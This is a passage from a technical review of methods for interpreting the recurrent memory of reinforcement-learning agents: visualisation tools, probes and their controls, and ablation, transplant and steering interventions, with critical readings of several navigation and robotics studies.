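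The tool first groups runs with similar ball paths. To compare two paths, it takes the distance from each point on one path to the nearest point on the other, averages these distances, does the same in the other direction, and averages the two results. The measure ignores timing, so the tool displays speed and duration separately.

The groups showed two kinds of failure. In some runs the ball got stuck before the centre, mostly when friction was high. In others it rolled past the gate it should have entered, mostly when friction was low and the ball started at the top right. The expert who developed the agent was surprised that the starting position mattered. Training the agent for another 300 steps from the top right removed the overshooting in the simulated tests, while training from random positions took about 10,000 steps. This is the tool's clearest practical result, but finding the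 problem required only the ball paths and test settings, not the LSTM's state.

To display that state, DynamicsExplorer uses principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the 256 units with directions, each a weighted mixture of units, and sorts them by how much the hidden states vary along them. The heat map has one row per direction and includes just enough directions to account for more than 90 per cent of the variation. The display is much smaller as a result, but a row no longer corresponds to one unit, and the heat map could leave out a direction with little variation that still affects the action.

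The tool can colour each row by its contribution to the action scores instead of its value. Let $h'$ be the hidden state expressed in the new directions, and let $h'_{(j)}$ be the same vector with every entry except entry $j$ set to zero. The contribution of direction $j$ is:

$$c_j = h'_{(j)} M^{-1} W$$

$M^{-1}$ converts the vector back to the original units, and $W$ holds the weights of the final layer. In one run, He and colleagues found that some directions with high values contributed little to the chosen action. This is a good reason not to treat strong colours as a measure of importance.

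To check a pattern, the user selects rows and a short interval, and the tool searches all runs for similar sequences. It uses dynamic time warping, which lets a four-frame rise match a six-frame rise. If $p_i$ is the pattern and $q_j$ the recorded sequence, the cost of the best match up to a given point is:

$$D_{i,j} = |p_i - q_j| + \min(D_{i-1,j-1},\ D_{i-1,j},\ D_{i,j-1})$$

The tool counts only the difference $|p_0 - q_j|$ for the first entry of the pattern, so a match can begin anywhere in the run. A low accumulated difference at the end of the pattern marks a match. The user can also search for a ball path and then compare the hidden states that accompany it.

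He and colleagues first used the search to compare the agent before and after the extra training. They selected the directions that differed most just before an overshoot and searched the runs of both versions. The six closest matches all came from the original agent, and in all six the ball overshot at the same gate. They concluded that this memory pattern contributed to the failure, but the evidence supports only an association. The LSTM receives images of the ball, so similar ball movements at the same gate would produce similar hidden states even if the mistake arose elsewhere. To test the causal claim, they would have to change the pattern and see whether the ball still overshot.

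In a second case, He and colleagues started from a series of identical tilts. When they searched with one direction, they found runs with the same actions but the ball in a different place. When they searched with two other directions, which also contributed strongly to the chosen tilt, they found eight sequences in which both the actions and the ball's position matched. They could not extend the result from that gate to the rest of the maze.

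DynamicsExplorer's developers also hoped to use it to adapt agents to the real maze, where the convolutional layers transferred better than the LSTM. Earlier work by the same group had found that retraining only the layers after the LSTM was enough. If so, the LSTM's state probably still contained useful information in the real maze, and the later layers had to learn to use it differently. DynamicsExplorer displays only the LSTM's hidden state, not its memory cell, so it may omit some of what the agent has stored.

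### Comparing agents, and newer tools

*VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for comparing agents, or checkpoints (versions of one agent saved at different stages of training). The tool projects observations from many episodes into one shared plot, usually with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. Lines connect consecutive steps, and another view marks points where the agents' paths split. Linked charts show rewards, value estimates and action probabilities.

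VISITOR can project a network's activations into a second plot and link each observation to its activations, but it has no heat map of recurrent units over time. A researcher could presumably plot hidden states this way, but would see only which ones are similar. Metz and colleagues chose to project activations partly because the reinforcement-learning experts they interviewed didn't expect to gain much from examining individual ones.

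Separately trained agents can store the same fact in different units, so their states can appear far apart in a shared plot even if they contain the same information. In a plot by Metz and colleagues, the states of two Ms. Pacman agents fall in different places, but this alone doesn't show that the agents represent the game differently. The problem is smaller for checkpoints of one agent, although what a unit represents can change during training.

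They tested the tool with eight experts on three Atari games and checked some of the experts' answers against known ones. Six of eight noticed that a Breakout agent narrowly missed shots it should have reached. In Seaquest, four of five saw that later checkpoints had learned to refill oxygen, but only two of five worked out that the agent had to collect divers first. After the first round, the experts rated the tool 4.4 out of 7 for comparing agents. Metz and colleagues then added new views, and two new experts rated it 6. These results concern behaviour that experts can check by watching the game, so they don't show how well people can interpret a recurrent memory.

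*Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the recurrent memory. Its tool, DRLIVE, ranks the units of recurrent Atari agents by several measures and covers both the hidden state and the LSTM's memory cell. Users can also alter the agent's inputs to test some hypotheses within the tool.

More recent work has mostly addressed other problems. *RLInspect* (2024) presents a tool for examining the training process. The five visual toolkits listed in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* date from 2017 to 2021, and *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still cites DRLViz and DRLIVE as the tools for recurrent memory. DRLViz's code is public and accepts recordings from other agents, but a heat map from an ordinary plotting library is enough for a first look at a small GRU.

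## Testing what the memory encodes with probes

A probe is a small model, separate from the agent, that a researcher trains to predict a known fact from the agent's hidden state. Heat maps and pattern searches can suggest that a unit records the health pack, but someone has to judge the match by eye, whereas a probe's predictions can be scored. If the probe predicts the distance to the target well in rooms that were not in its training data, the hidden state contains information about that distance.

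### The procedure

To test for a fact in the simulator data, such as whether the floor ahead is free, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Record rollouts, and save the hidden state $h_t$ and the fact $y_t$ at every step.
2. Set some rooms aside for testing.
3. Train the probe on the other rooms to predict $y_t$ from $h_t$, without changing the agent's weights.
4. Score the probe's predictions in the test rooms.
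5. Repeat the training and scoring with control data in place of the hidden states.

For a quantity such as distance, the score is often the correlation between the predicted and true values. For a yes-or-no fact, a common score is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a random "yes" step than to a random "no" step. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If the target is in view at 5 per cent of steps, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95 per cent of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

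### Linear probes and boosted trees

A linear probe predicts the fact from a weighted sum of the units:

$$\hat{y}_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

Ridge regression, a common way to train one, chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether unit 10 is above 0.2, and makes a prediction at the end. Gradient boosting sums many trees, fitting each new tree to the errors of the sum so far. If a fact is true when exactly one of two units is positive, a tree can detect it with two tests, but no weighted sum of the two units can separate the true cases from the false ones.

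A linear probe computes weighted sums, as the agent's final layer does, so any fact it detects is in a form that the final layer could use directly. Boosted trees can also detect facts in other forms, so their success is weaker evidence that the agent's next action depends on the fact. When a linear probe fails, the memory may still encode the fact in a nonlinear form. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of language models, calls such a failure weak evidence of absence.

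Trees are also insensitive to the scale of their inputs. A unit that varies between 0.5000 and 0.5001 can be as useful to a tree as one that varies between -1 and 1, although the smaller variation would hardly change the action scores.

### Controls

A probe can score highly for several reasons besides a learned memory. One is that even a GRU with random weights mixes its inputs into the hidden state, and a probe can often recover them. The researcher therefore feeds the same recorded images to an untrained copy of the agent and trains a second probe on its hidden states. Only the difference between the two scores can be due to training.

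The fact may also be visible in the current image. To check this, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on the current input alone, which consists of the feature vector $f_t$ and any goal sensor reading. If this probe does as well as the one trained on $h_t$, the $h_t$ probe's score is not evidence of memory.

The third control is to split the data by scene rather than by step. If a researcher picks a fifth of all steps at random for testing, about 96 per cent of the test steps will be next to a training step. Consecutive hidden states are nearly identical, so the probe can score well on those test steps by repeating the training step's label. Splitting by episode removes this problem, but if the same kitchen appears in both the training and test sets, the probe can still memorise where its refrigerator is.

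*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a further check for probes of language models. Hewitt and Liang also train the probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtract its score on those from its score on the real labels. They call the difference selectivity. In one of their comparisons, a trained layer was about as good as a random representation for predicting parts of speech but had much higher selectivity. Similar probe scores on a trained and an untrained network therefore don't prove that training changed nothing.

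Selectivity is an imperfect check on memorisation, because the score on random labels depends on the representation as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this score dropped substantially when the probe was applied to a random model instead of a trained one. In navigation, a probe tested on new rooms would also fail on random labels whatever its capacity, because the labels it learned for places in one room would not apply in another.

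Elapsed time carries over to new rooms, and many facts change with it, such as how many places the agent has visited. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models by checking whether its probes can separate successful from failed states at the same position in the text. A navigation researcher could likewise compare hidden states from the same step of different episodes, where elapsed time can't help the probe.

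### The agents and data in iSEE

Dwivedi and colleagues applied probes to PointNav and ObjectNav agents in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. They call their method iSEE (Interpretability System for Embodied Agents). In these agents, a 512-unit GRU receives the image features and a description of the goal.

They used two convolutional networks. One is ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that had already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and whose weights stayed fixed. The other is a five-layer CNN that learned together with the rest of the agent. Their performance differed greatly between the tasks:

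| Agent | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNav, ResNet | 45.8% | 0.23 |
| ObjectNav, small CNN | 12.4% | 0.056 |
| PointNav, ResNet | 92.5% | 0.755 |
| PointNav, small CNN | 87.8% | 0.712 |

Each trained agent had an untrained counterpart. All the weights were random in the small CNN version, but the ResNet version had random weights only in the GRU. Its convolutional network kept its ImageNet weights, so this agent could already recognise objects.

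All eight networks received the images from the same human-steered paths, which included deliberate collisions and repeat visits. The training rooms had 59 paths of about 480 steps each, or about 28,000 samples, and the validation rooms had 42 paths of about 470 steps each, or about 20,000 samples. Because neighbouring steps are so similar, the validation set provides closer to 42 independent samples than 20,000.

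The researchers trained a separate set of boosted trees for each fact, with each tree at most ten levels deep. Training and testing took eight seconds. The facts included the target's distance and direction, whether it was visible, how much of the image it covered, the agent's distance and direction from its starting point, and whether the agent had visited its current location before. For reachability, they checked 36 points around the agent, spaced every 30 degrees at distances of two, four and six grid steps.

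### What the ObjectNav memory contained

A probe on the ResNet agent's hidden state predicted whether the point two grid steps ahead was reachable, with a correlation of 0.45 and an AUC of 0.75. The AUC means that the probe ranked a reachable case above an unreachable one three times out of four, while the correlation means that it explained only about a fifth of the variation. Probes on the other three ObjectNav networks, including the untrained ResNet, did much worse.

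The score was highest for points in front of the agent and lowest for points behind it, as one would expect if the information came mostly from the current image. Dwivedi and colleagues probed only the GRU, not the output of the convolutional network, so they can't tell how much of the score depends on memory. The result does show that training made obstacles ahead easier to decode.

The result for visited places is better evidence of memory, because the current image doesn't normally show where the agent has been. The trained ResNet agent again scored higher than the other three networks. During training, the scores for visited places, reachability and target visibility also improved more than those for other facts. Elapsed time could account for part of the visited-places score, and the study does not control for it.

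The agent's distance and direction from its starting point were hardly more predictable than in the untrained networks. Collisions were also hard to predict for all four, although *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) reports collision-detecting units in agents without a camera.

### Untrained PointNav networks that predict obstacles

In PointNav, the probes predicted reachability well in every direction, even from the untrained networks. The probes' accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the agents learned a map of their surroundings.

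PointNav agents have a position sensor that gives the distance and direction of the target at each step. Dwivedi and colleagues removed one input at a time to separate the sensor's contribution from the camera's. The fixed paths made this possible, since losing an input couldn't change the agent's route.

They first replaced the position sensor's readings with random noise. Reachability was then easier to predict in front of the agent than behind it, as in ObjectNav. It was no easier to predict from the trained ResNet agent than from its untrained counterpart, so features learned from photographs were apparently enough. With the small CNN, obstacles ahead were easier to predict from the trained agent than from the untrained one.

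They then restored the sensor and replaced the image with zeros, and the points behind the agent became the easiest to predict. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest this is because a change in the distance to the target from one step to the next shows that the agent has moved, so the place it just left is reachable. A network that keeps the last two sensor readings could predict this without any knowledge of the room.

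These tests show where the information came from, but the GRU never received a black image or a random target position in training, and these inputs may have disturbed the rest of its state. A drop in the score after removing an input can therefore overstate how much that input normally contributes.

The tests also do not show whether the agent uses the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews evidence that probes can learn to predict a property irrelevant to the model's task.

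### Ranking units with Shapley values

A probe that takes all 512 units as input doesn't directly show which ones matter most to its prediction. Dwivedi and colleagues ranked the units with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. A unit's Shapley value is the change in the prediction when that unit's value is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the units.

Suppose a probe uses two units, A and B, to estimate the probability that the target is visible. Its average prediction is 0.30 when neither unit's value is known, 0.70 when only A is known, 0.40 when only B is known, and 0.90 when both are known.

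| Order | Change due to A | Change due to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B, then A | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The two averages add up to 0.60, the full difference between 0.30 and 0.90. For $M$ units, the value of unit $i$ is:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_R \left[ f(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^R) \right]$$

The sum runs over every order $R$. $P_i^R$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in that order, and $f$ is the probe's expected prediction when only the units in the set are known. 512 units have far too many orders to enumerate, but an efficient algorithm gives exact values for trees, which is one reason Dwivedi and colleagues chose trees. To rank the units, they average the absolute value of $\phi_i$ over all validation samples.

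For most facts, the values fell sharply after the first few units. Unit 10 ranked first for target visibility in the ResNet ObjectNav agent, and its activation was high when the target was visible. Unit 402 was among the top four for reachability ahead, and its activation was high when something blocked the way.

The ranking shows which units the probe relies on, and the agent may rely on different ones. If units A and B always have the same value, the trees may split only on A, so A receives all the importance and B none, even if the agent's final layer relies on B. The sharp fall in the importance values may also be partly due to trees splitting on only one of several matching units, rather than to the agent storing each fact in a few units.

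### Removing the top-ranked units

To test whether the agent needs the highly ranked units, Dwivedi and colleagues fixed each one at its average activation over the training episodes and let the agent navigate on its own. In the ResNet ObjectNav agent, removing the ten units most relevant to target visibility in this way cut SPL much more than removing 50 random units. Removing more of the target units also lowered the success rate. Evidently, the agent took longer paths when a few of these units were removed and missed the target more often when more were removed.

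Removing the reachability units lowered SPL less and raised the success rate. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the agent explored more. Removing 50 random units, about a tenth of the GRU, had no significant effect, which they take as a sign of redundancy.

In the small-CNN PointNav agent, removing 50 reachability units made almost no difference. The memory contained reachability information, but the agent either didn't need it or also stored it in other units.

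They also removed units that were not relevant to any fact the agents had learned:

| Irrelevant units removed | ObjectNav SPL | ObjectNav success | PointNav SPL | PointNav success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.227 | 45.5% | 0.714 | 87.9% |
| 25% | 0.225 | 44.5% | 0.659 | 86.5% |
| 50% | 0.204 | 41.9% | 0.314 | 57.8% |

Removing half of these units more than halved the PointNav agent's SPL, so at least some of them mattered to the agent. Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that the units may encode facts missing from the list. They don't report the effect of removing the same number of random units, so the drop may be partly due to how many units were removed. A probe can test only for facts that someone has thought of, and *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* (2021) gives this as a reason for studying the memory's dynamics instead.

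### When a unit's label is misleading

The clearest example of the risk in naming units is the probe for the PointNav agent's distance from its starting point. The probe predicted this distance from the trained networks but not from the untrained ones, so it passed the control that reachability had failed. When the researchers removed the 50 units ranked highest for this distance, SPL and the success rate fell almost to zero. These results could easily have been taken to mean that the agent navigates by tracking how far it has come.

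However, six of those 50 units were also among the top 50 for distance to the target, and removing only these six caused a drastic drop. Dwivedi and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the agent losing its information about where the target was. They don't report removing the other 44 units while keeping these six, which would test whether distance from the start also matters.

The distance from the start and the distance to the target are easy to confuse because they are related. On a straight path of length $L$, they add up to $L$. A probe can therefore predict the distance from the start by combining a unit that encodes the distance to the target with some information about $L$, even if no unit encodes the distance from the start. The human paths were not straight, so the relation would have been looser for them.

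Unit 311, the top-ranked unit for distance from the start, was almost constant, with a variance of 4.9 × 10⁻⁹, or a typical deviation of about 0.00007 on a scale from -1 to 1. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the trees combined it with units that encode the target. Because a unit's scale doesn't affect how trees split on it, the trees could have used differences far too small to have much effect on the agent's actions. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights would probably have made almost no use of this unit.

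Even the label "target visibility" for unit 10 is uncertain. In both images of the published example, the agent faces a bowl, but the unit's activation is negative at about three metres and positive at about one metre. This fits "the target is close" at least as well as "the target is in view". An ObjectNav episode succeeds only when the target is visible and within one metre, so tracking closeness would help the agent.

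A probe's label therefore means only that the unit helped predict the fact on the recorded paths. Before naming the unit after that fact, a researcher should check which other facts it predicts and record paths on which those facts don't change together in the same way. For example, when an agent walks straight to the target, its distance from the start grows as its distance to the target shrinks, so a unit that tracks one also predicts the other. If the agent instead sets off away from the target, both distances grow, and only a unit that encodes distance to the target would reverse the direction in which its activity changes.

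Several units may also encode a fact together. Dwivedi and colleagues studied each unit individually and acknowledge that their method can't explain how units jointly predict a fact. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) uses canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted combinations of units that correlate with weighted combinations of behaviour measures. Disturbing the most informative combinations sharply worsened a recurrent agent's navigation in mazes.

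### Earlier positions in a drone's memory

Probes can also test for facts about the past. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to reach a destination while avoiding ten other aircraft. Its policy has a 64-unit LSTM. The drone has no camera, and the researchers describe no convolutional encoder, so the results concern recurrent memory but not memory of images. The input is a short list of numbers giving the distance and direction of up to three nearby aircraft, the age of those readings, the distances to the edges of the flight area, the distance and direction of the destination, and the drone's own recent turns. The destination readings are available for five steps and then blank for 40.

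The researchers fitted linear ridge probes to the hidden states from 250 simulated flights and tested them on 250 others. They scale each fact to have a variance of 1 and use the score:

$$D = 1 - \text{RMSE}^2$$

RMSE is the root-mean-square error. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

| Fact | Score |
|---|---|
| Next action | 0.91 |
| Present position | 0.80 to 0.86 |
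| Present distance to the nearest aircraft | 0.72 |
| Position and nearest-aircraft distance 10 steps earlier | 0.72 to 0.84 |
| Position and nearest-aircraft distance 30 steps earlier | 0.55 to 0.64 |
| Nearest-aircraft distance 10 steps later | 0.70 |
| Nearest-aircraft distance 30 steps later | 0.69 |

Conrad and colleagues interpret the scores for earlier positions as a gradually fading memory trace. But a drone can't fly far in 30 steps, so its present position already gives a good idea of where it was. The paper doesn't report how well a probe would do given only the present position or the current input.

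A rough estimate is possible from the settings they give. The drone flies at 1.5 metres per second and each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so it covers at most 1.5 metres in 10 steps and 4.5 metres in 30. The flight area is 20 metres wide. Let $s^2$ be the variance of one position coordinate and $m$ the average squared change in that coordinate between the two times. If the coordinate has the same average and variance at both times, the correlation between its earlier and present values is:

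$$r = 1 - \frac{m}{2s^2}$$

A linear prediction from the exact present position would score $r^2$. If the probe recovers the present position only with score $D_0$, and its errors have nothing to do with the earlier position, the prediction scores $D_0 r^2$. Assume that positions are spread evenly over the area, which makes $s^2$ about 33 square metres, and that the drone flies straight in a random direction:

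| Steps back | From the exact present position | From the position the probe recovers | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.64 |

On these assumptions, the present position alone could account for the scores for earlier positions. The estimate for 30 steps is sensitive to how spread out the drone's positions are. If their standard deviation were 4 metres instead of 5.8, the present position would give a score of only 0.37 to 0.40, and the hidden state would have to contain more information. That could be a memory of the path, but the drone's present direction of flight would also help to estimate earlier positions.

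Decoding the present position from the LSTM isn't evidence of memory either, because every input includes the distances to the edges. A linear probe on the current input should recover the present position almost perfectly and might do better than the probe on the LSTM, even for earlier positions. An untrained network would be another useful control, but the study reports none.

The score for the nearest aircraft hardly drops between the present and 30 steps later, even though the traffic can change a lot in those three seconds. Conrad and colleagues attribute this to information in the memory about how the encounter will develop. When discussing another result, they also note that future values often converge towards the present ones near the end of a mission. If this also happened here, it would make the future look easier to predict.

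Their main experiment gives better evidence that the drone uses its memory. A supervisor, such as a collision-avoidance system or a remote pilot, took over the steering for 10 or 20 steps while the LSTM kept updating. After the interruption, facts about the past became harder to decode, generally more so than facts about the present. The flights were divided into four groups by how much the probe scores had dropped. In the group with the smallest drop, 39 per cent of flights failed although the matching uninterrupted flight had succeeded. This share rose to 54 per cent in the group with the largest drop.

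The interrupted drone is also in a different place, so the researchers copied its LSTM state into the matching uninterrupted flight without changing that drone's position. This raised the later collision rate by 4.6 per cent. Resetting the memory after an interruption also made collisions more frequent, so the old state must have contained something useful. These interventions show that the LSTM's state affects the flight, but they don't show that the drone uses a record of its earlier positions.

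### Positions up to 100 steps away

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied an agent that searches for food and water in a 96-by-96 grid world while avoiding predators. The agent has a 512-unit GRU but an ordinary feedforward layer instead of a convolutional encoder. A ridge probe predicted the distance and direction from the agent's present position to its position at another time. For up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, the probe was more accurate than a baseline calculated from the agent's average displacement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues see this as a sign of long memory and planning.

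The baseline is weaker than it looks because it ignores the agent's position. These agents often return to their starting point, so an agent far to the east of it will probably move west. A probe that recovers the present position can predict this even if the memory contains no plan. A fairer baseline would predict the displacement from the agent's true present position and direction of movement.

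The researchers also trained each probe on the first 75 per cent of every episode and tested it on the rest, so the same arenas appear in both the training and test data. But they report that one probe works across many arenas, which makes memorised layouts a less likely explanation for its success.

The main agents had learned to output their position relative to the start as well as to earn reward. In their most informative control, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained new agents without the position task. The probes no longer did better than the baseline, and the new agents performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones. The researchers conclude that reward alone did not lead the network to encode its position, although a linear probe could have missed a position stored in a more complicated form.

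## Changing the memory to test what the agent uses

A probe can find information in the hidden state that has no effect on what the agent does. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the DRLViz agent's hidden state, its five action scores change by:

$$\Delta u_t = Wv$$

The final layer's weight matrix $W$ has five rows and 128 columns, so $Wv$ is zero for every $v$ in a subspace of at least 123 dimensions. A probe can use information in that subspace even though the information doesn't affect the final layer's output. The information could still affect a later action, though it won't necessarily, because the GRU computes the next hidden state from all 128 units.

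Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained agents without the position task. These agents moved in nearly the same patterns as the main agents, so most of the behaviour apparently didn't need the position information that the probe had found in the main agents. This evidence is indirect, because the newly trained agents may have learned another way to get around.

A more direct test is to change the trained agent's memory. A researcher can ablate units, cut the history to the last few steps, transplant a hidden state from another run, or add a chosen vector. Each change can create a hidden state that never occurs in a real run, and the agent may behave oddly because the state is unfamiliar, regardless of the information it contains.

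### Ablating units

To ablate a unit, the script overwrites its value with a constant at every step while the agent navigates. If performance falls, the agent probably relies on changes in that unit's value. The test doesn't show what the unit encodes, and a unit whose ablation has no effect may be redundant.

The choice of constant affects the result. Jaunet and colleagues used zero when they halved an agent's memory, while Dwivedi and colleagues used each unit's average. Suppose a unit normally stays between 0.7 and 0.9 and averages 0.8. Setting it to 0.8 keeps it within its normal range, but setting it to zero puts it far outside that range and may also change other units whose gates depend on it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls zero arbitrary for this reason. In a GRU, every unit also starts the episode at zero, so holding a unit at zero on step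 300 may make the agent act as if the event that unit records had not happened yet.

The average can be just as unrealistic. A unit that is -0.8 before the agent collects the health pack and 0.8 afterwards may average 0, a value it never has in a real run. Resample ablation avoids this by copying the unit's value from another run. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled choice, because every replacement activation occurs naturally. But if two units always match, resampling only one still creates an unnatural combination. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the best constant for each component, so that a poor choice of constant is less likely to explain a fall in performance.

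*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation remove only information that varies between the recorded inputs. If all the recordings come from one building, the ablation leaves intact anything the unit encodes about that building as a whole. Repeating the ablation with a different replacement value, and then with the same number of randomly chosen units, can help show whether the result depends on the value or the units chosen.

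### Cutting the history to the last k steps

To limit the agent to its last $k$ observations, the script rebuilds the hidden state from zero before every action:

$$h_{t-k} = 0, \qquad h_i = \Psi(h_{i-1}, f_i) \quad \text{for } i = t-k+1, \ldots, t$$

The researcher then raises $k$ until performance stops improving. This estimates how far back the agent's useful information goes, without the researcher having to guess what that information is.

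This can overestimate how much the agent relies on memory, because a zero state normally occurs only at the start of an episode. For example, the CartPole policies of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues got worse when their state was set to zero, although they hardly needed a memory. Cutting the history also removes all older information at once, so it can't show whether the agent's behavior changed because it forgot a dead end or because it forgot an item.

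Training a new agent with limited memory avoids the unfamiliar states, but it tests how much memory the task requires, not how much the original agent uses. When Conrad and colleagues did this for their drone, a version with no memory fell short of the performance threshold in their training programme, while the recurrent version passed it at every stage.

### Transplanting a hidden state

In a transplant, a researcher saves the hidden state from one run, loads it into another, and lets the agent continue. If the donor run had already collected the red armour, for example, the researcher would predict that the recipient will head for the health pack. Behaviour that follows the donor's history is good evidence that the agent uses what its memory contains.

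Memory copied from a donor run may conflict with what the camera shows, for example because the two rooms have different layouts, and this conflict alone may make the agent wander. Reloading the run's own state should change nothing, and using memory from a donor with the same relevant history should change little.

*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) removed the conflict by constructing pairs of histories that end in exactly the same present. Its policies control robot arms and store past observations in a memory bank instead of a GRU. In one task, the robot lifts a block from a tray and later has to put it back. By then the candidate trays are empty, so the current image doesn't show which one the block came from.

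Swapping the memory changed the robot's action in all 64 pairs. The robot chose the correct tray in 72.9 per cent of decisions, but only 20 pairs were correct in both directions with all three random seeds. Most failures involved one location, where the robot was right 11.5 per cent of the time, compared with at least 86.5 per cent at each of the other three. In a different task, the swap changed the action in all 24 pairs but never changed which tray the robot chose, so counting changed actions alone would have made memory look equally useful in both tasks.

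Zhang and colleagues also replaced the memory during ordinary runs of the first task. When the new memory held a history that pointed to the opposite tray, each of the two policies went to that tray in all 48 runs. With their own history restored, the policies succeeded in 48 of 48 and 47 of 48 runs. After an early swap, none of the runs showed a clear choice at first, but all of them later followed the memory they had received. A researcher who compares only the next action could miss this effect.

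### Adding a chosen vector

The researcher can also push the hidden state in one direction:

$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha v$$

A common choice for $v$ is the average hidden state when some fact is true minus the average when it is false, and $\alpha$ sets how much of $v$ is added. If adding the vector for "health pack collected" makes the agent head for the blue sphere, then changing the hidden state in that direction is enough to produce the behaviour. This result is more specific than that of an ablation, which usually only makes the agent perform worse.

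A large enough edit in almost any direction will change the agent's action, so an edit's effect should be compared with that of random vectors of the same length. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) uses 20 random vectors to test whether robot-control models use a decoded signal about their own rotation when they turn. It also adds the direction that encodes the target's bearing, to check that an edit at that point in the network can affect the turn. Without that check, a lack of effect might only mean the edit was in the wrong place.

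Adding a vector to a GRU's hidden state can push units outside their normal range. A unit can't normally exceed 1, but adding 0.5 to a unit at 0.9 gives 1.4. If the vector is added at every step, the changes also build up. With a fixed update gate $z$ and a fixed candidate, adding $\alpha$ at every step moves the unit towards $\alpha / z$ above its normal value, which is 10 above when $\alpha = 0.1$ and $z = 0.01$. Adding the vector only once avoids the build-up, but a unit with an update gate of 0.9 loses nine tenths of the change at the next step.

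### Blind agents that remember a building

The main agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* are LSTMs without a convolutional network, and they sense only their own position and heading. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues chose this design to isolate memory, since an agent without a camera has to work out where the walls are from its own movements. The task is PointNav in scanned buildings. Each LSTM has three layers of 512 units, and each unit has a hidden value and a cell value, so the memory holds 3,072 numbers.

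In buildings new to them, the blind agents reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes, with an SPL of 62.9 per cent. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of buildings, succeeded in 94.0 per cent, with an SPL of 83.0 per cent. The blind agents arrive about as often but take longer paths, mostly along walls. They still do better than a handwritten rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets. Even when the researchers supplied the direction to turn at each wall, the rule's SPL was only 46 per cent.

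Wijmans and colleagues limited the agents' history to the last $k$ steps to find out how far back the memory goes. With one step, the agents almost never succeeded. Performance kept rising as $k$ increased to about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

The researchers acknowledge that cutting the history puts the agent in unfamiliar situations, because it might not have taken the same actions if it had started there. The position readings may make this worse. As the procedure is written, they are still measured from the true start, so an agent with an empty memory can receive a reading that places it 20 metres from the start. Agents trained with a fixed limit performed better than agents whose history was cut after training, but the largest limit that was practical to train, 256 steps, did not match unlimited memory. Long memory is therefore useful in this task, though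 the figure of 1,000 steps is only approximate.

The memory also records collisions. A linear probe predicted whether the last action had caused one with 98 per cent accuracy, and with 96 per cent accuracy using only 10 of the 3,072 units. The researchers compare this with 50 per cent for guessing, which is the right baseline only if half the steps are collisions. A plot of the 10 units showed four clusters: collisions, forward moves without a collision, left turns and right turns. A collision sensor would help an agent follow walls. Ablating the 10 units and checking whether the agent can still follow walls would test whether it uses them.

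### What the transplanted memory shows

In their main experiment, Wijmans and colleagues let one agent travel from a start to a goal, then gave its final memory to a second agent at the same start:

$$(h_0, m_0)^{\text{second}} = (h_T, m_T)^{\text{first}}$$

Here $m$ is the LSTM's cell and $T$ is the last step of the first run. The second agent reached the goal with an SPL of 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first. It did equally well going from the goal back to the start.

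Part of that gain does not come from memory, because the second agent runs only in episodes where the first one succeeded. The first agent's SPL in those episodes was about 66 (62.9 divided by 0.951). Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network moved along the same path, scored about 13 points lower than those that started with the first agent's memory. That difference is a better estimate of what the memory contributed.

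The second agent saved distance by leaving out detours. The researchers labelled 216 episodes by hand and found at least one loop in the first agent's path in 62 per cent of them. These loops lasted 101 steps on average. The second agent also crossed floor that the first had never visited. In episodes where the first path was inefficient, the second path averaged 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first, and 0.55 metres on the way back. One forward step is 0.25 metres, so these shortcuts mostly stayed close to the old path.

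The second agent has the same architecture as the first, but it was trained separately with transplanted memories and learned to use them. In this respect it resembles a probe that outputs movements instead of predictions. The experiment shows that the first agent's memory contains enough information about the building for taking shortcuts, but not that the first agent would use it that way. Loading the memory into an unchanged copy of the first agent would test whether it does.

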